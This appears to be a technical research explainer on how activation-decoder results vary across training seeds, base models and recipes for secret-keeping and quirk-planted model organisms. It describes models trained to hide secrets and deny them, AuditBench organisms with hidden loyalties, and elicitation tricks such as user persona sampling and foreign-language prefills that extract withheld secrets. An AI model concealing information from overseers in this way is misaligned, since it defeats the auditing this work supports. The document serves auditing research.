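# How activation decoder results vary across training seeds, base models and organism recipes

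## Activation decoders, secret-keeping models and the sources of variation

An activation decoder is a method that turns a language model's internal activations into words. Researchers build decoders because a model can use information that never appears in its answers, and auditors want to read that information. They mostly test decoders on model organisms (organisms for short), which are models deliberately trained to have a particular secret, belief or behaviour, so researchers know the right answer before the test. A good score on one organism does not show what the score would be if the same secret were trained again from another random seed, planted in another base model, or planted by another method, which are three separate questions.

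### Activations, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations. Each layer adds its own contribution to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream. Each list can be treated as a vector, with a direction and a length in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning to a human reader, so researchers use decoders to interpret them.

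Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised data set. The model it starts from is called the base model, which here includes models that their developers have already tuned for chat. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the base model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Switching the adapter off restores the base model exactly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to train its decoder with one model in memory, which produces the activations with the adapter off and learns to describe them with the adapter on.

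### How an activation oracle works

That decoder is an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. It is normally a copy of the base model plus an adapter. Activation oracles build on LatentQA, an earlier approach that trained models to answer questions about activations on fairly narrow topics.

The procedure starts with the target model, the one under study. The researcher runs it on some text, the target prompt, and saves the activation vectors from one layer, usually about halfway up. Say there are three vectors from a film review. The researcher then writes a second text, the oracle prompt, which contains the layer number, three placeholder tokens (plain question marks) and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle begins to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer,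 each saved vector goes in at its own placeholder, by the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved vector and ‖ ‖ means length. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as the activation it joins. The remaining layers run as usual and the oracle writes its answer.

For example, in two dimensions, let h = (3, 4), which has length 5. The saved vectors (0, 200) and (0, 0.02) are both rescaled to (0, 5), so h′ = (3, 9) in either case. The oracle receives the direction of v but not its size. This is convenient because vectors from any layer can be used without calibration. But when the input is a difference between two models, a minute difference goes in at the same strength as a huge one.

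Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some 64,000 were questions about hidden instructions given to the model before a conversation, 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, and 600,000 required the oracle to predict neighbouring text from activations. All the activations came from the base model, with no secret planted in it. An oracle that extracts a secret from an organism is therefore working on activations from a model that was not used in its training. Activations from organisms made in different ways may not all be equally far from the training activations.

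A wrong answer from an oracle therefore has more than one possible cause. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates the presence of a concept in the activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and the oracle can lack that ability even when the concept is present. A right answer can mislead too. Anthropic, the AI company that co-developed the method, warns in its account that an oracle might use scattered hints to reach a conclusion that the target model never drew, such as that the user is Irish, or might confabulate a plausible guess. Each decoding score applies to a particular pairing of decoder and organism.

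### Simpler decoders and newer ones

The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into next-token probabilities, using the same final step the model applies to its last activation. The output is a ranked list of tokens. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that a hidden word, "smile", stood out in the later layers of a model that never wrote it.

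A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature comes with a short description or a set of related tokens, and the auditor reads these for the most active features.

Steering changes the text a model generates by adding a chosen vector to its activations. It works as a decoder when the vector is the difference between an organism's activations and its base model's, and someone reads the resulting text for signs of what the training added.

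Natural language autoencoders are a more recent kind of trained decoder. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explains that the training signal is the quality of the rebuilt activation, whereas oracles learn from questions with known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the autoencoders' explanations still contain verifiably false claims about the input, and that more training does not reduce the rate of these claims.

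Most decoders can work on an organism's activations directly, or on the difference between those activations and those of a reference model without the planted behaviour. The second method, called diffing, makes the task easier but requires a reference model, which an auditor may not have.

### What an organism supplies

If an oracle reports that an ordinary model takes its user for a doctor, there is no known correct answer to compare the report with. Training a secret into the model provides one, and the secret can also be checked against the model's behaviour, where it should show up. A model trained to use a piece of information without stating it is called a secret-keeping organism. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the three families of these organisms that most of this literature uses.

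The Taboo organism plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about one word but must never write it. In a training conversation for "gold", the user guesses "diamond", and the organism replies that the element's abbreviation is also Australia's country code. The word "gold" never appears in the training data, so the organism has to infer it from 300 conversations containing hints. Another 150 examples train it to refuse when a user demands the word.

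The user-gender organism has a male and a female version, each trained on 500 first-person questions with answers that suit a user of that gender. For example, when asked about the recommended daily intake of iron, the female version learns to answer 18 mg and the male version 8 mg. Further examples train both versions to say, when asked, that they cannot know the user's gender.

The third secret is an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters and digits, and placed in the prompt alongside an ordinary question. One such string decodes to a request for a telegram, and the organism answers the question with STOP between its sentences. The organism is also trained never to reveal the instruction.

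The first two families use Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with nine billion parameters, and the third uses Llama 3.3 70B because its task needs a model that can handle Base64. Each new Taboo word or gender requires a new organism because the secret is stored in the weights. The third family's side instructions are in the prompt, so one organism can be tested with any number of secrets, but a test of twenty instructions still covers only one model.

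Cywiński and colleagues confirmed that the organisms had learned their secrets. For instance, they asked each Taboo organism to give a hint about any word and checked whether the hint pointed to the planted one. The organisms did about as well as base models that had the secret in their prompt. Other groups have since built secret-keeping organisms on newer models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), for example, adds forty secret-word organisms for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-27B.

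The fullest study of variation, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), uses a different sort of organism, one with a planted quirk. Quirks are behaviours or beliefs that the organism is not necessarily trained to hide. One family of organisms holds eight false beliefs about baking (for example, that a cake should be baked at 450°F, not 350°F), one favours Italian food, and one mentions submarines whenever military matters come up. A user who asks about cake has a fair chance of seeing the baking quirk. The base models are also small, at about a billion parameters. The study's results are therefore established only for quirks in small models, and applying them to secret-keeping models is an inference.

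### Three ways to plant a behaviour

Transcript distillation is supervised fine-tuning on conversations that show the behaviour directly. The model learns to reproduce the assistant's replies in those conversations. All three secret-keeping families fit this description.

Synthetic document fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning on invented documents that describe the behaviour or belief. For the quirks above, Szablewski and colleagues used a language model to write news articles, advertisements and résumés that incorporate the quirk. These documents contain no examples of the organism itself behaving that way.

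DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. For each answer, take the log of its probability under the model in training, minus the log of its probability under a frozen reference copy. Call this quantity Δ. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( β · (Δ preferred − Δ rejected) )

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly a given gap counts. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer and away from the other. In the baking family the two answers differ only in the one false fact, so everything they share pulls in both directions at once. Transcript distillation in the same study keeps the prompt and the preferred answer and drops the rejected one. The quirk text is then identical under the two objectives, which is about as clean a comparison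 as one could ask for.

A recipe is everything that defines how an organism is made except its base model and random seed: the training objective, the data source, the data mixture and the amount of training. The data mixture is how much unrelated material is combined with the relevant examples. Cywiński and colleagues added ten turns of ordinary chat for every turn that taught a Taboo word or a gender, after the Taboo secrets proved unrealistically easy to decode in an earlier version without the chat. A run is one execution of a recipe on one base model with one random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples.

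### Where a score can vary

Decoding accuracy is the share of attempts in which the decoder's output is scored as naming the planted secret or quirk. Two other measures help interpret it. The quirk expression rate is the share of an organism's answers to relevant prompts that show the planted behaviour, and a quirk may be easier to decode when the organism shows it more often. The noise floor is the score a decoder gets when its output is judged against a quirk the organism does not have, for example when a judge checks descriptions of the baking organism for submarines.

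Decoding accuracy can move for reasons at seven levels:

- The secret. One word may be easier to read out of a model than another, and a gender offers two options where a word offers thousands.
- The recipe, with all its ingredients.
- The base model. An oracle is a copy of the base model, so a new base model normally brings a new oracle with it, and a comparison between base models is also a comparison between decoders.
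- The run.
- The decoder, including the layer it works on and whether it uses diffing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) replicates the quirk study's measurements and, like the original, reports the best score over several layers.
- The prompt, which covers both the text given to the organism and the wording of the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) puts a two-way question to an oracle in both orders, because the option named last may have an advantage.
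- The judge. This is often another language model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Some set-ups put an investigator model before it, to turn the decoder's raw output into a guess, and *How to train your model organism* uses a different investigator from the original study.

Variation at one of these levels can be mistaken for variation at another. In the earlier Taboo paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained twenty organisms, each with a different word. If two of them give different scores, the cause could be the word or the training run, and separating the two would take several runs per word, not more tests on the same twenty organisms.

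The levels also nest, which makes sample sizes misleading. Szablewski and colleagues made 240 investigator calls for each organism, combining two layers, four batches of target prompts, ten wordings of the question and three repeats, but all 240 concern one training run. The invented numbers below illustrate the problem with four organisms that share a recipe and a base model and differ only in their seed. The same decoder is tried on each organism with 10 prompts and then with 1,000.

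| Organism | Correct with 10 prompts | Correct with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 8 (80%) | 790 (79%) |
| Run B | 4 (40%) | 410 (41%) |
| Run C | 1 (10%) | 120 (12%) |
| Run D | 6 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| All four runs | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 1,920 of 4,000 (48%) |

An evaluator who has only run A measures 80% at first and 79% after a hundred times as much testing. The extra prompts make the figure for run A very precise, but they do not move it towards 48%, the average over the four runs, because the 31-point difference comes from the organism. If the evaluator had trained run C instead, the same testing would have produced a precise 12%. Forty answers spread over four organisms give an estimate closer to the four-run average than a thousand answers from one. The same limit applies to real evaluations such as that of Cywiński and colleagues, who built a Taboo test set of 1,000 prompt-and-response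 pairs and averaged their results over three organisms. For predicting how the next Taboo organism would score, their sample size is three.

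## The headline results and what would count as replicating them

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on the three secret-keeping families in December 2025, producing the scores that later work tests. They report 21% on Taboo, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, and 59% on the side instruction, against 52%. On user gender, the oracle was right about 97% of the time, ten points above the earlier best. Cywiński and colleagues published the earlier scores with the organisms in October 2025.

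All of these figures come from direct prompts, in which the user explicitly asks for the secret. One is written as an administrator's command. In another, the user says the game is over and asks what the word was. The organisms have learned to refuse, so their replies usually reveal nothing about the secret. In Cywiński and colleagues' procedure, a small language model called the auditor receives the prompt, the reply and whatever a decoder has extracted, and then guesses the secret. The baseline is the auditor's score when it receives only the prompt and the reply.

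They also tried black-box methods, which use only a model's input and output text. The best of these was user persona sampling, in which the researcher writes the opening of the user's next message, such as "Yes, it's:", and lets the organism complete it. The idea is that the organism learned to keep its secret when writing as the assistant but may not keep it when writing as the user.

| Method (direct prompts) | Taboo | Side instruction | User gender |
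|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Best earlier interpretability method | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Activation oracle | 21 | 59 | 97 |
| Best black-box method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The best earlier interpretability method differed in each column. It was the logit lens for Taboo, and for the side instruction it was a closely related method that lists the tokens whose input vectors point in nearly the same direction as the activation. For gender, it was the feature descriptions from a sparse autoencoder.

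The oracle clearly leads only on Taboo. On gender it roughly ties with user persona sampling, and on the side instruction it is far behind. Better prompts would probably raise the black-box score on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues think training suppressed the English token for the secret word specifically. When they prefilled the start of the organism's reply and asked for the word in another language, the organism revealed it much more often. The oracle's 21% therefore beats the black-box methods in the main benchmark, but may not beat the best prompt someone could write.

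### What each number rests on

| | Taboo | Side instruction | User gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms behind the oracle's score | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Organisms behind the earlier scores | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Training runs per secret | 1 | 1, shared by all instructions | 1 |
| Recipes per secret | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Test set for the earlier scores | 100 prompts, 10 replies each | 20 prompts × 20 instructions, 4 replies each | 100 prompts, 10 replies each |
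| What counts as success | Naming the word | Similarity of the best of five guesses | Naming the gender (chance is 50%) |

The side-instruction score measures how close the auditor's best guess comes to the true instruction, so it is not strictly a decoding accuracy. The auditor makes five guesses, a GPT-4 model rates each one, and only the highest rating counts. An average of 52 could mean that the auditor recovered about half the instructions perfectly and the rest not at all, or that its best guess for every instruction was about half right. The oracle tends to answer in whole sentences, so Karvonen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 shorten each answer to a phrase before scoring it.

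The same average can also come from very different results on individual organisms, especially when it is far from 0% or 100%. Suppose the oracle names the word every time on four Taboo organisms, one time in five on another, and never on the remaining fifteen. The average is 21%, just as it would be if the oracle succeeded about a fifth of the time on every organism. The difference matters to an auditor with one model to examine. The gender score can vary less between organisms. If the male and female versions count equally, an average of 97% means that neither can be below 94%. So two separate training runs both gave high scores, which is decent evidence even though two is a small number.

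The error bars do not show how much results vary between training runs. For example, Cywiński and colleagues report a best black-box score of 96.76 ± 0.04 on the side instruction. That score comes from one organism, so whatever the ± measures, it cannot include differences between training runs. An error bar on a Taboo average can include differences between organisms, but with only one organism per word, it cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of the run.

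The kind of secret and the base model are tied together in the same way. The oracle's lower score on the side instruction than on gender could come from either, or from the different scoring. (Karvonen and colleagues did repeat Taboo on Qwen3-8B, which is a result about the base model.)

The comparison with earlier methods on Taboo has a less obvious flaw, which is that Karvonen and colleagues did not rerun those methods. They compared published scores averaged over three organisms with an oracle score averaged over twenty, and the three organisms' secret words may have been harder or easier than the twenty. The oracle also answers a question directly, whereas with the logit lens a small auditor has to work from a list of a hundred tokens. Cywiński and colleagues found that their auditors handled large amounts of material poorly, so a better auditor might have done better with the same tokens.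 The gap of 21 to 4 is large enough that some gap would probably remain in a fair rerun. There is much less reason for confidence in the gap of 59 to 52, which comes from a single organism.

The oracles' fourth auditing task, which does not involve secret-keeping organisms, is better suited to comparing base models. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B were each trained separately on three sets of bad advice, about finance, medicine and extreme sports. The six resulting organisms allow a comparison of base models with the training data held fixed, though still with one run per combination. Using diffing, the oracle scored 2 out of 5, the same as the earlier diffing method. But a score of 3 or more requires the auditor to notice that something is wrong with the model, and only one of the six organisms gave broadly misaligned answers at a significant rate (18%). Both methods were therefore close to the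 highest score available, so their tie is weak evidence that they are equally good.

### The claim that a secret can be decoded at all

"The result replicated" can mean at least five things. The least demanding is that a decoder can recover the secret from this kind of organism at all. Testing this means training the organism again and checking whether the decoder names the secret more often than it would if the secret were absent. The rate does not matter much, so the claim would still hold if a decoder fell from 21% to 6% on new Taboo organisms with a noise floor near zero.

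The important control is to give the auditor tokens from the untouched base model. Cywiński and colleagues did this well, using ordinary requests for hints instead of direct demands. From the hints alone, the auditor guessed the Taboo word 42% of the time. Adding logit-lens tokens from the organism raised this to 84%, while adding the same kind of tokens from the base model lowered it to 19%, because they were irrelevant and misled the auditor. So the useful signal came from the fine-tuning. The result for the side instruction is less clear, because the base model can already decode some Base64, and one set of its tokens raised the score slightly, from about 24 to 27.

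An oracle's right answer may also come from the prompt text rather than from anything the organism learned. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 oracles and found that many answers were too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when asked for detail. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text near the activation and answers from that text alone. How much this weakens the headline results depends on the secret. A direct Taboo prompt does not contain the secret word, so reconstructing the prompt would not reveal it. The side instruction, however, is in the prompt in Base64, and an oracle built from Llama 3.3 70B could in principle reconstruct the string and decode it itself. Retraining the organism would not rule this out, since the same shortcut would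 work on the new one. Running the oracle on the base model's activations for the same prompts would be a natural check.

### The claim that it is decoded at a stated rate

"Oracles recover 21% of Taboo words" is a much stronger statement, and someone who wants to use an oracle in an audit may need it. If an oracle finds nothing in a suspect model, that result is reassuring when oracles recover nine in ten hidden words, but it means little when they recover only one in five.

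Replicating a rate requires training several new organisms and getting an average close to the original. Confidence intervals that account for variation between organisms determine how close it needs to be. Replication also requires the same protocol, because the rate depends on the whole procedure. With the logit lens on Taboo, switching from requests for hints to direct demands lowered the auditor's success rate from 84% to 4%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that an organism can refuse a demand without internally representing the secret, so a decoder has little to detect in many of the replies. If a new group retrained the organisms, asked for hints and got 80%, its result would neither confirm nor refute the 4%.

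### The claim that one decoder beats another

Testing whether a ranking replicates means running both decoders on the same new organisms and comparing their scores on each one. If an organism is hard for both decoders to read, both scores drop, but the same decoder may still score higher. This often makes a ranking easier to replicate than a rate.

In the Taboo results, logit-lens tokens stayed ahead of sparse-autoencoder descriptions even when both rates fell sharply. They led by 84.0% to 62.4% on requests for hints and by 4.1% to 1.4% on direct demands. The organisms were the same in both cases, and only the type of prompt changed. The invented figures below show the same pattern when someone retrains three organisms with new seeds.

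| Organism | Decoder A | Decoder B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1, original run | 35% | 8% | 27 |
| Word 2, original run | 20% | 3% | 17 |
| Word 3, original run | 8% | 1% | 7 |
| Average, original runs | 21% | 4% | 17 |
| Word 1, new run | 12% | 4% | 8 |
| Word 2, new run | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| Word 3, new run | 3% | 1% | 2 |
| Average, new runs | 7% | 2% | 5 |

Decoder A outperforms decoder B on all six organisms, so a researcher would choose A from either the original results or the new ones. But A's success rate has fallen to a third of the original 21%, and its lead over B has shrunk from 17 points to 5. The new results therefore replicate the claim that A outperforms B, but not the claim that A finds the secret 21% of the time.

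The ranking can also flip when the rates barely change. The oracle leads 59 to 52 on the side instruction. If a retrained organism lowered the oracle's score by four points and raised the earlier method's by four, the earlier method would lead 56 to 55, though most people would say that both rates had roughly held. The gap is even smaller on gender, where the oracle scores 97.0% and user persona sampling scores 97.7%. Karvonen and colleagues got 99.5% by giving the oracle only the last ten tokens' activations, which puts it ahead without any change to the organism.

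### The claim that a change to the decoder's training helps

Karvonen and colleagues also claim that oracles improve with more, and more varied, training data. They trained oracles on hidden instructions only, then added the yes-or-no questions, then the task of predicting neighbouring text. The full mixture gave the best score in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two.

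Only four of the twelve combinations behind the ten-out-of-twelve result involve secret-keeping organisms: Taboo on two base models, gender on one and the side instruction on one. The other eight come from two tests, each run on four models. In one, an oracle classifies ordinary text, with no organism involved. The other uses models that learned facts about a hundred invented people, such as a favourite food, and were not trained to hide anything. The gains were uneven. On the invented people, the open-weight models went from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 scored around 35% and the choice of training data made no clear difference to its score.

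This result compares different oracles, so a replication has to retrain the oracles as well as the organisms. Otherwise, the effect of one lucky training run could be mistaken for the effect of a better training mixture. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the learning rate (how large a step each training update takes), the oracle trained only on hidden instructions scored 91% on gender at the best setting and 65% at the next best. The full-mixture oracle was stable at all but the highest setting. Someone who compared the two mixtures at only one learning rate could therefore report a gain of more than twenty points that mostly reflects the choice of learning rate. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each mixture, train several oracles on each, and compare them on the same organisms.

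A replication also has to separate the variety of the training data from its volume. On Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues trained on 400,000 examples, 60% of them from the text-prediction task. This did better on most measures than the same number of examples without that task, and the full million examples did best overall. Variety and volume therefore both seem to help, at least on that base model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trains oracles on text that the target model itself produced, and on questions that text inversion cannot answer, and finds modest but significant reductions in vagueness and false statements. This replicates the general claim that better training data makes better oracles, but it leaves open whether the specific mixture from 2025 helps on newly trained secret-keeping organisms.

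### The claim that one recipe is harder to read than another

The last claim is that, for a fixed decoder, a secret planted in an organism with one recipe is harder to decode than the same secret planted with another. The headline scores cannot test this because each secret comes with a single recipe. The closest evidence is the observation that Taboo words were easier to decode before Cywiński and colleagues mixed ordinary chat into the training data.

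A proper test would train the same secret word into the same base model with both recipes, repeat each recipe with several seeds, and use one decoder throughout. The gap between recipes should be large compared with the spread among runs of the same recipe. With one run per recipe, that spread is unknown, and a 20-point gap could be entirely due to the seeds. Even several runs are not enough if one recipe teaches the word less well. An organism that barely learned its word will be hard to decode, but this wouldn't show that the recipe hides words. The test should therefore first measure how strongly each organism learned its word.

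## Matching the organisms before comparing them

A recipe that teaches a behaviour weakly can look like one that hides it well, so comparing recipes requires organisms that show the behaviour about equally often. Researchers usually have to adjust the training to achieve this, because different recipes rarely produce equal rates by default.

Matching is the wrong step for some questions. To find out how much a decoder's score would change if someone reran the same recipe with a new seed, the evaluator should leave the settings unchanged. A rerun may teach the quirk more weakly, and that is part of the variation being measured. The evaluator should measure and report the quirk expression rate but not correct it.

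### The design of the Lottery study

Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant their three quirks (false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and submarines in military answers) in two base models: OLMo2-1B, whose training data is public, and Google's gemma-3-1b-it. None of their organisms learned to hide anything.

Six of the seven methods start from a finished chat model. They use DPO, transcript distillation or synthetic document fine-tuning, each in two versions. The unmixed version uses only quirk data, while the mixed version adds an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, introduces the quirk during the model's ordinary post-training, which is closer to how a real model might pick one up. It trains on OLMo's own set of about 378,000 preference pairs, with fewer than 2.5% of them changed or added to carry the quirk.

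Three quirks, seven methods and two base models give 42 organisms. The baking organisms on OLMo also have two further seeds each, which adds 14. Five more submarine organisms on OLMo use a second, fully synthetic data set, which brings the total to 61. (The first version of the paper, from July 2026, had 54.)

Another 96 organisms come from knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Each student has a different base model from its teacher and trains on the teacher's answers to relevant prompts, whether or not they show the quirk. There are eight teachers for each quirk and base model: the seven trained organisms and an ordinary model prompted to behave as if it had the quirk. Each teacher has two students, one trained with unrelated data mixed in and one without.

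### Tuning until the rates agree

The two main settings to tune are the learning rate and the amount of data. To measure the result, Szablewski and colleagues gave each organism 435 prompts on the relevant subject, took one answer per prompt, and had a Gemini model judge whether each answer showed the quirk. The table gives the quirk rates for the organisms in the main comparison, using the first seed for the baking organisms.

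| Quirk | OLMo before training | OLMo organisms | Gemma before training | Gemma organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking facts | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% | 2.8% | 28.7–31.7% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% | 2.8% | 9.2–14.7% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% | 15.2% | 72.2–78.2% |

Within each quirk and base model, the rates lie within 6 points of each other, except for the two OLMo baking organisms trained on synthetic documents, which have rates of 24.4% and 23.4%.

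With 435 prompts, a match can be confirmed only to within about 6 points. A measured rate of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 435), or 2.2 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The measured rates of two organisms with the same true rate could therefore differ by up to about 6 points by chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many prompts.

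The same 6-point difference matters much more for a weak quirk than for a strong one. On OLMo, the untrained model has an Italian-food rate of 3.0%. Mixed transcript distillation raises it to 9.2% and unmixed DPO to 14.5%, so the gain from DPO is nearly twice as large (11.5 points against 6.2). For submarines on OLMo, the smallest and largest gains are 54.2 and 59.8 points, a difference of about a tenth. The judge is also least reliable on Italian food, where its verdicts matched the known labels in 89% of cases, against 99% for the other two quirks. For both reasons, comparisons within the Italian-food family are the least well controlled.

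The organisms outside the main comparison are less closely matched. Rates in the synthetic submarine set range from 67.8% to 80.7%. After retraining with a second seed and the same settings, the baking organisms reached 33.6% with integrated DPO and only 24.1% with mixed DPO. It is therefore worth checking the rates for a particular pair before using it to compare recipes.

### Leakage, blind investigation and coherence

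An organism can show its quirk at the right rate on relevant prompts and still be a poor test if it also shows the quirk on unrelated ones. If it brings up submarines when a user asks about gardening, a decoder could find the quirk by picking up the subject of the current answer. Szablewski and colleagues therefore ran every organism on 1,000 general prompts, after removing any that touched on its quirk. In the main comparison, no trained organism showed its quirk in more than 1.0% of these answers. The maximum was 1.3% for students of trained teachers and 3.2% for students of prompted teachers. The prompted models themselves showed their quirks in 1.5% to 12.5% of answers, even though most of their instructions explained at length when not to.

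*How to train your model organism* uses a stricter version of this check for its organisms, which have planted medical biases such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. It tests each organism on two sets of medical cases that differ only in whether the trigger, here the patient's gender, is present. An organism that gives the biased answer in both sets has learned to prefer that answer regardless of the trigger, which prompts about unrelated subjects would not reveal.

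The next check is whether someone could find the quirk without a decoder. A language model that has not been told the quirk reads the organism's ordinary answers to 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, such as requests for a bedtime story or a list of hobbies, and guesses what is odd about the organism. A second model rates from 1 to 5 how well each guess matches the true quirk. Nearly all the trained organisms scored low, which is the desired result.

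The submarine organisms trained on synthetic documents failed because the blind investigator could identify submarines from their ordinary answers. A decoder's success on them would therefore be weak evidence of its ability. Szablewski and colleagues excluded all four, two on each base model, along with the eight students distilled from them. The two on OLMo had quirk expression rates of 72.9% and 74.9%, close to those of the other submarine organisms, so matching expression rates alone would not have excluded them.

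Their measured leakage was also only 1.0% to 2.0%, but this measure can miss relevant answers. The judge counts an answer only when it contains both a military setting and a submarine, so a children's story about a friendly submarine would not count as leakage. An investigator who read several such stories would quickly notice the pattern. This may be why the investigation detected what the leakage count mostly missed, and it is a good reason to run both.

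The last check, coherence, is whether the answers still make sense. It removed one more student, an OLMo model distilled from an Italian-food teacher. That student also had an unusually high quirk expression rate of 17.0%, against 11.7% for its teacher. After all exclusions, 57 of the 61 trained organisms and 87 of the 96 students remain.

### What equal rates leave unequal

Organisms often need very different amounts of training to show a behavior at similar rates. To reach similar Italian-food rates on OLMo, mixed DPO needed 256 examples, mixed transcript distillation needed 3,904, and integrated DPO processed all 378,301. These organisms also differ in objective and learning rate, so if one is harder to decode, matching their rates does not show which difference was responsible.

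Organisms with the same average rate can also behave differently on individual prompts. Two baking organisms could both score 30% even if one mostly repeats the false oven temperature while the other spreads its errors over all eight facts. Scoring each fact separately would reveal this. One organism could also show the quirk every time on 30% of prompts, while the other shows it 30% of the time on every prompt. Sampling several answers per prompt would reveal that difference.

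General ability can differ as well. *How to train your model organism* retested 19 of the OLMo organisms on general knowledge, conversation quality and whether their reasoning still resembled the base model's. Its most striking example is a pair of baking organisms with the same quirk rate, about 71%. One answered ordinary questions normally and the other fell into repeating itself. (That 71% is far above the roughly 30% in the table. The prompts, the judge or the released version of the organisms may have differed, so rates from two studies should not be matched against each other.)

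Such damage may affect decoding. Across the 19 organisms, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general ability, with a correlation of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for conversation quality. These are only correlations, and the group is small and mixes several quirks and recipes. The direction of the relationship also varied. Among the organisms with medical biases, the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more about a racial bias when the organism had kept more of its medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias when it had kept more of its conversation quality. No simple formula can correct a decoding score for damage, so it is better to prevent the damage or match organisms on it too.

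One way to reduce it is to move the finished organism part of the way back to its base model. If W₀ is a weight in the base model and W₁ the same weight in the organism, the new weight is

W = W₀ + q · (W₁ − W₀)

With q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and with q = 0 it is the base model. For a LoRA organism, q multiplies the adapter. In one organism with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before (72% at the start, 74% to 76% after), but at 0.6 and below it became too rare to count as planted. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's level. An evaluator could adjust q to match organisms without retraining them, but would need to change it in small steps because the bias drops sharply between 0.8 and 0.6.

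### Organisms that changed in unintended ways

Released organisms often have side effects that a quirk rate doesn't measure. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note on a few weeks of work, tested three published collections. One was AuditBench, whose organisms have hidden behaviours such as secret loyalties and were also trained not to confess them. Most organisms kept their general knowledge scores but became worse at following instructions and less consistent in their stated preferences. One AuditBench organism built on Qwen3-14B used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100% before the training.

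Several AuditBench organisms also repeated their training documents without being asked. Those documents describe PRISM-4, a fictional AI system made by a fictional institute called Nexus. Of 18,584 answers from the Qwen organisms trained on such documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these answers, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of the unconnected ones also stated the organism's hidden behaviour as if it were established fact.

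Some people who replied to the note questioned how serious this is. One of the people who built AuditBench said they had trained the Qwen models without any reasoning, in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. The main AuditBench results use Llama models. Another reader argued that the drops in general knowledge were small, and that an organism trained to be poetic or flattering would be expected to follow instructions less precisely. That seems right for some of the organisms tested. But the same reader accepted that the planted behaviours are more conspicuous than they should be in a test of auditing methods. This is the more serious problem for decoders, because an organism that recites its own description gives the decoder a text to summarise. The leakage check and the blind investigation are designed to catch this.

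A quirk or secret can also fail to appear where an evaluator expects it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used two methods for finding differences between models' answers to compare the female version of the user-gender organism with its base model. The comparison used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The methods showed that the organism's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, but neither showed that it assumed a female user.

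The organism did assume a female user on the original example questions, such as what to wear to a wedding, so the training had not failed. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out this assumption. The study collected 200 answers to each of these from both models. Each model assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A larger test on 513 especially suitable prompts, chosen from nearly 20,000, gave the same result. The judges were inconsistent about phrases like "especially for women", so the tests could have missed a small effect. Still, the organism seems to assume a female user mainly on questions like those in its training data.

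This matters when testing a decoder on ordinary conversations. The activations may contain little to detect, as with the refused demands on Taboo, so a decoder that reports nothing may be correct. The prompts used to match organisms should therefore resemble those used to test the decoder.

### The equivalent check for a secret

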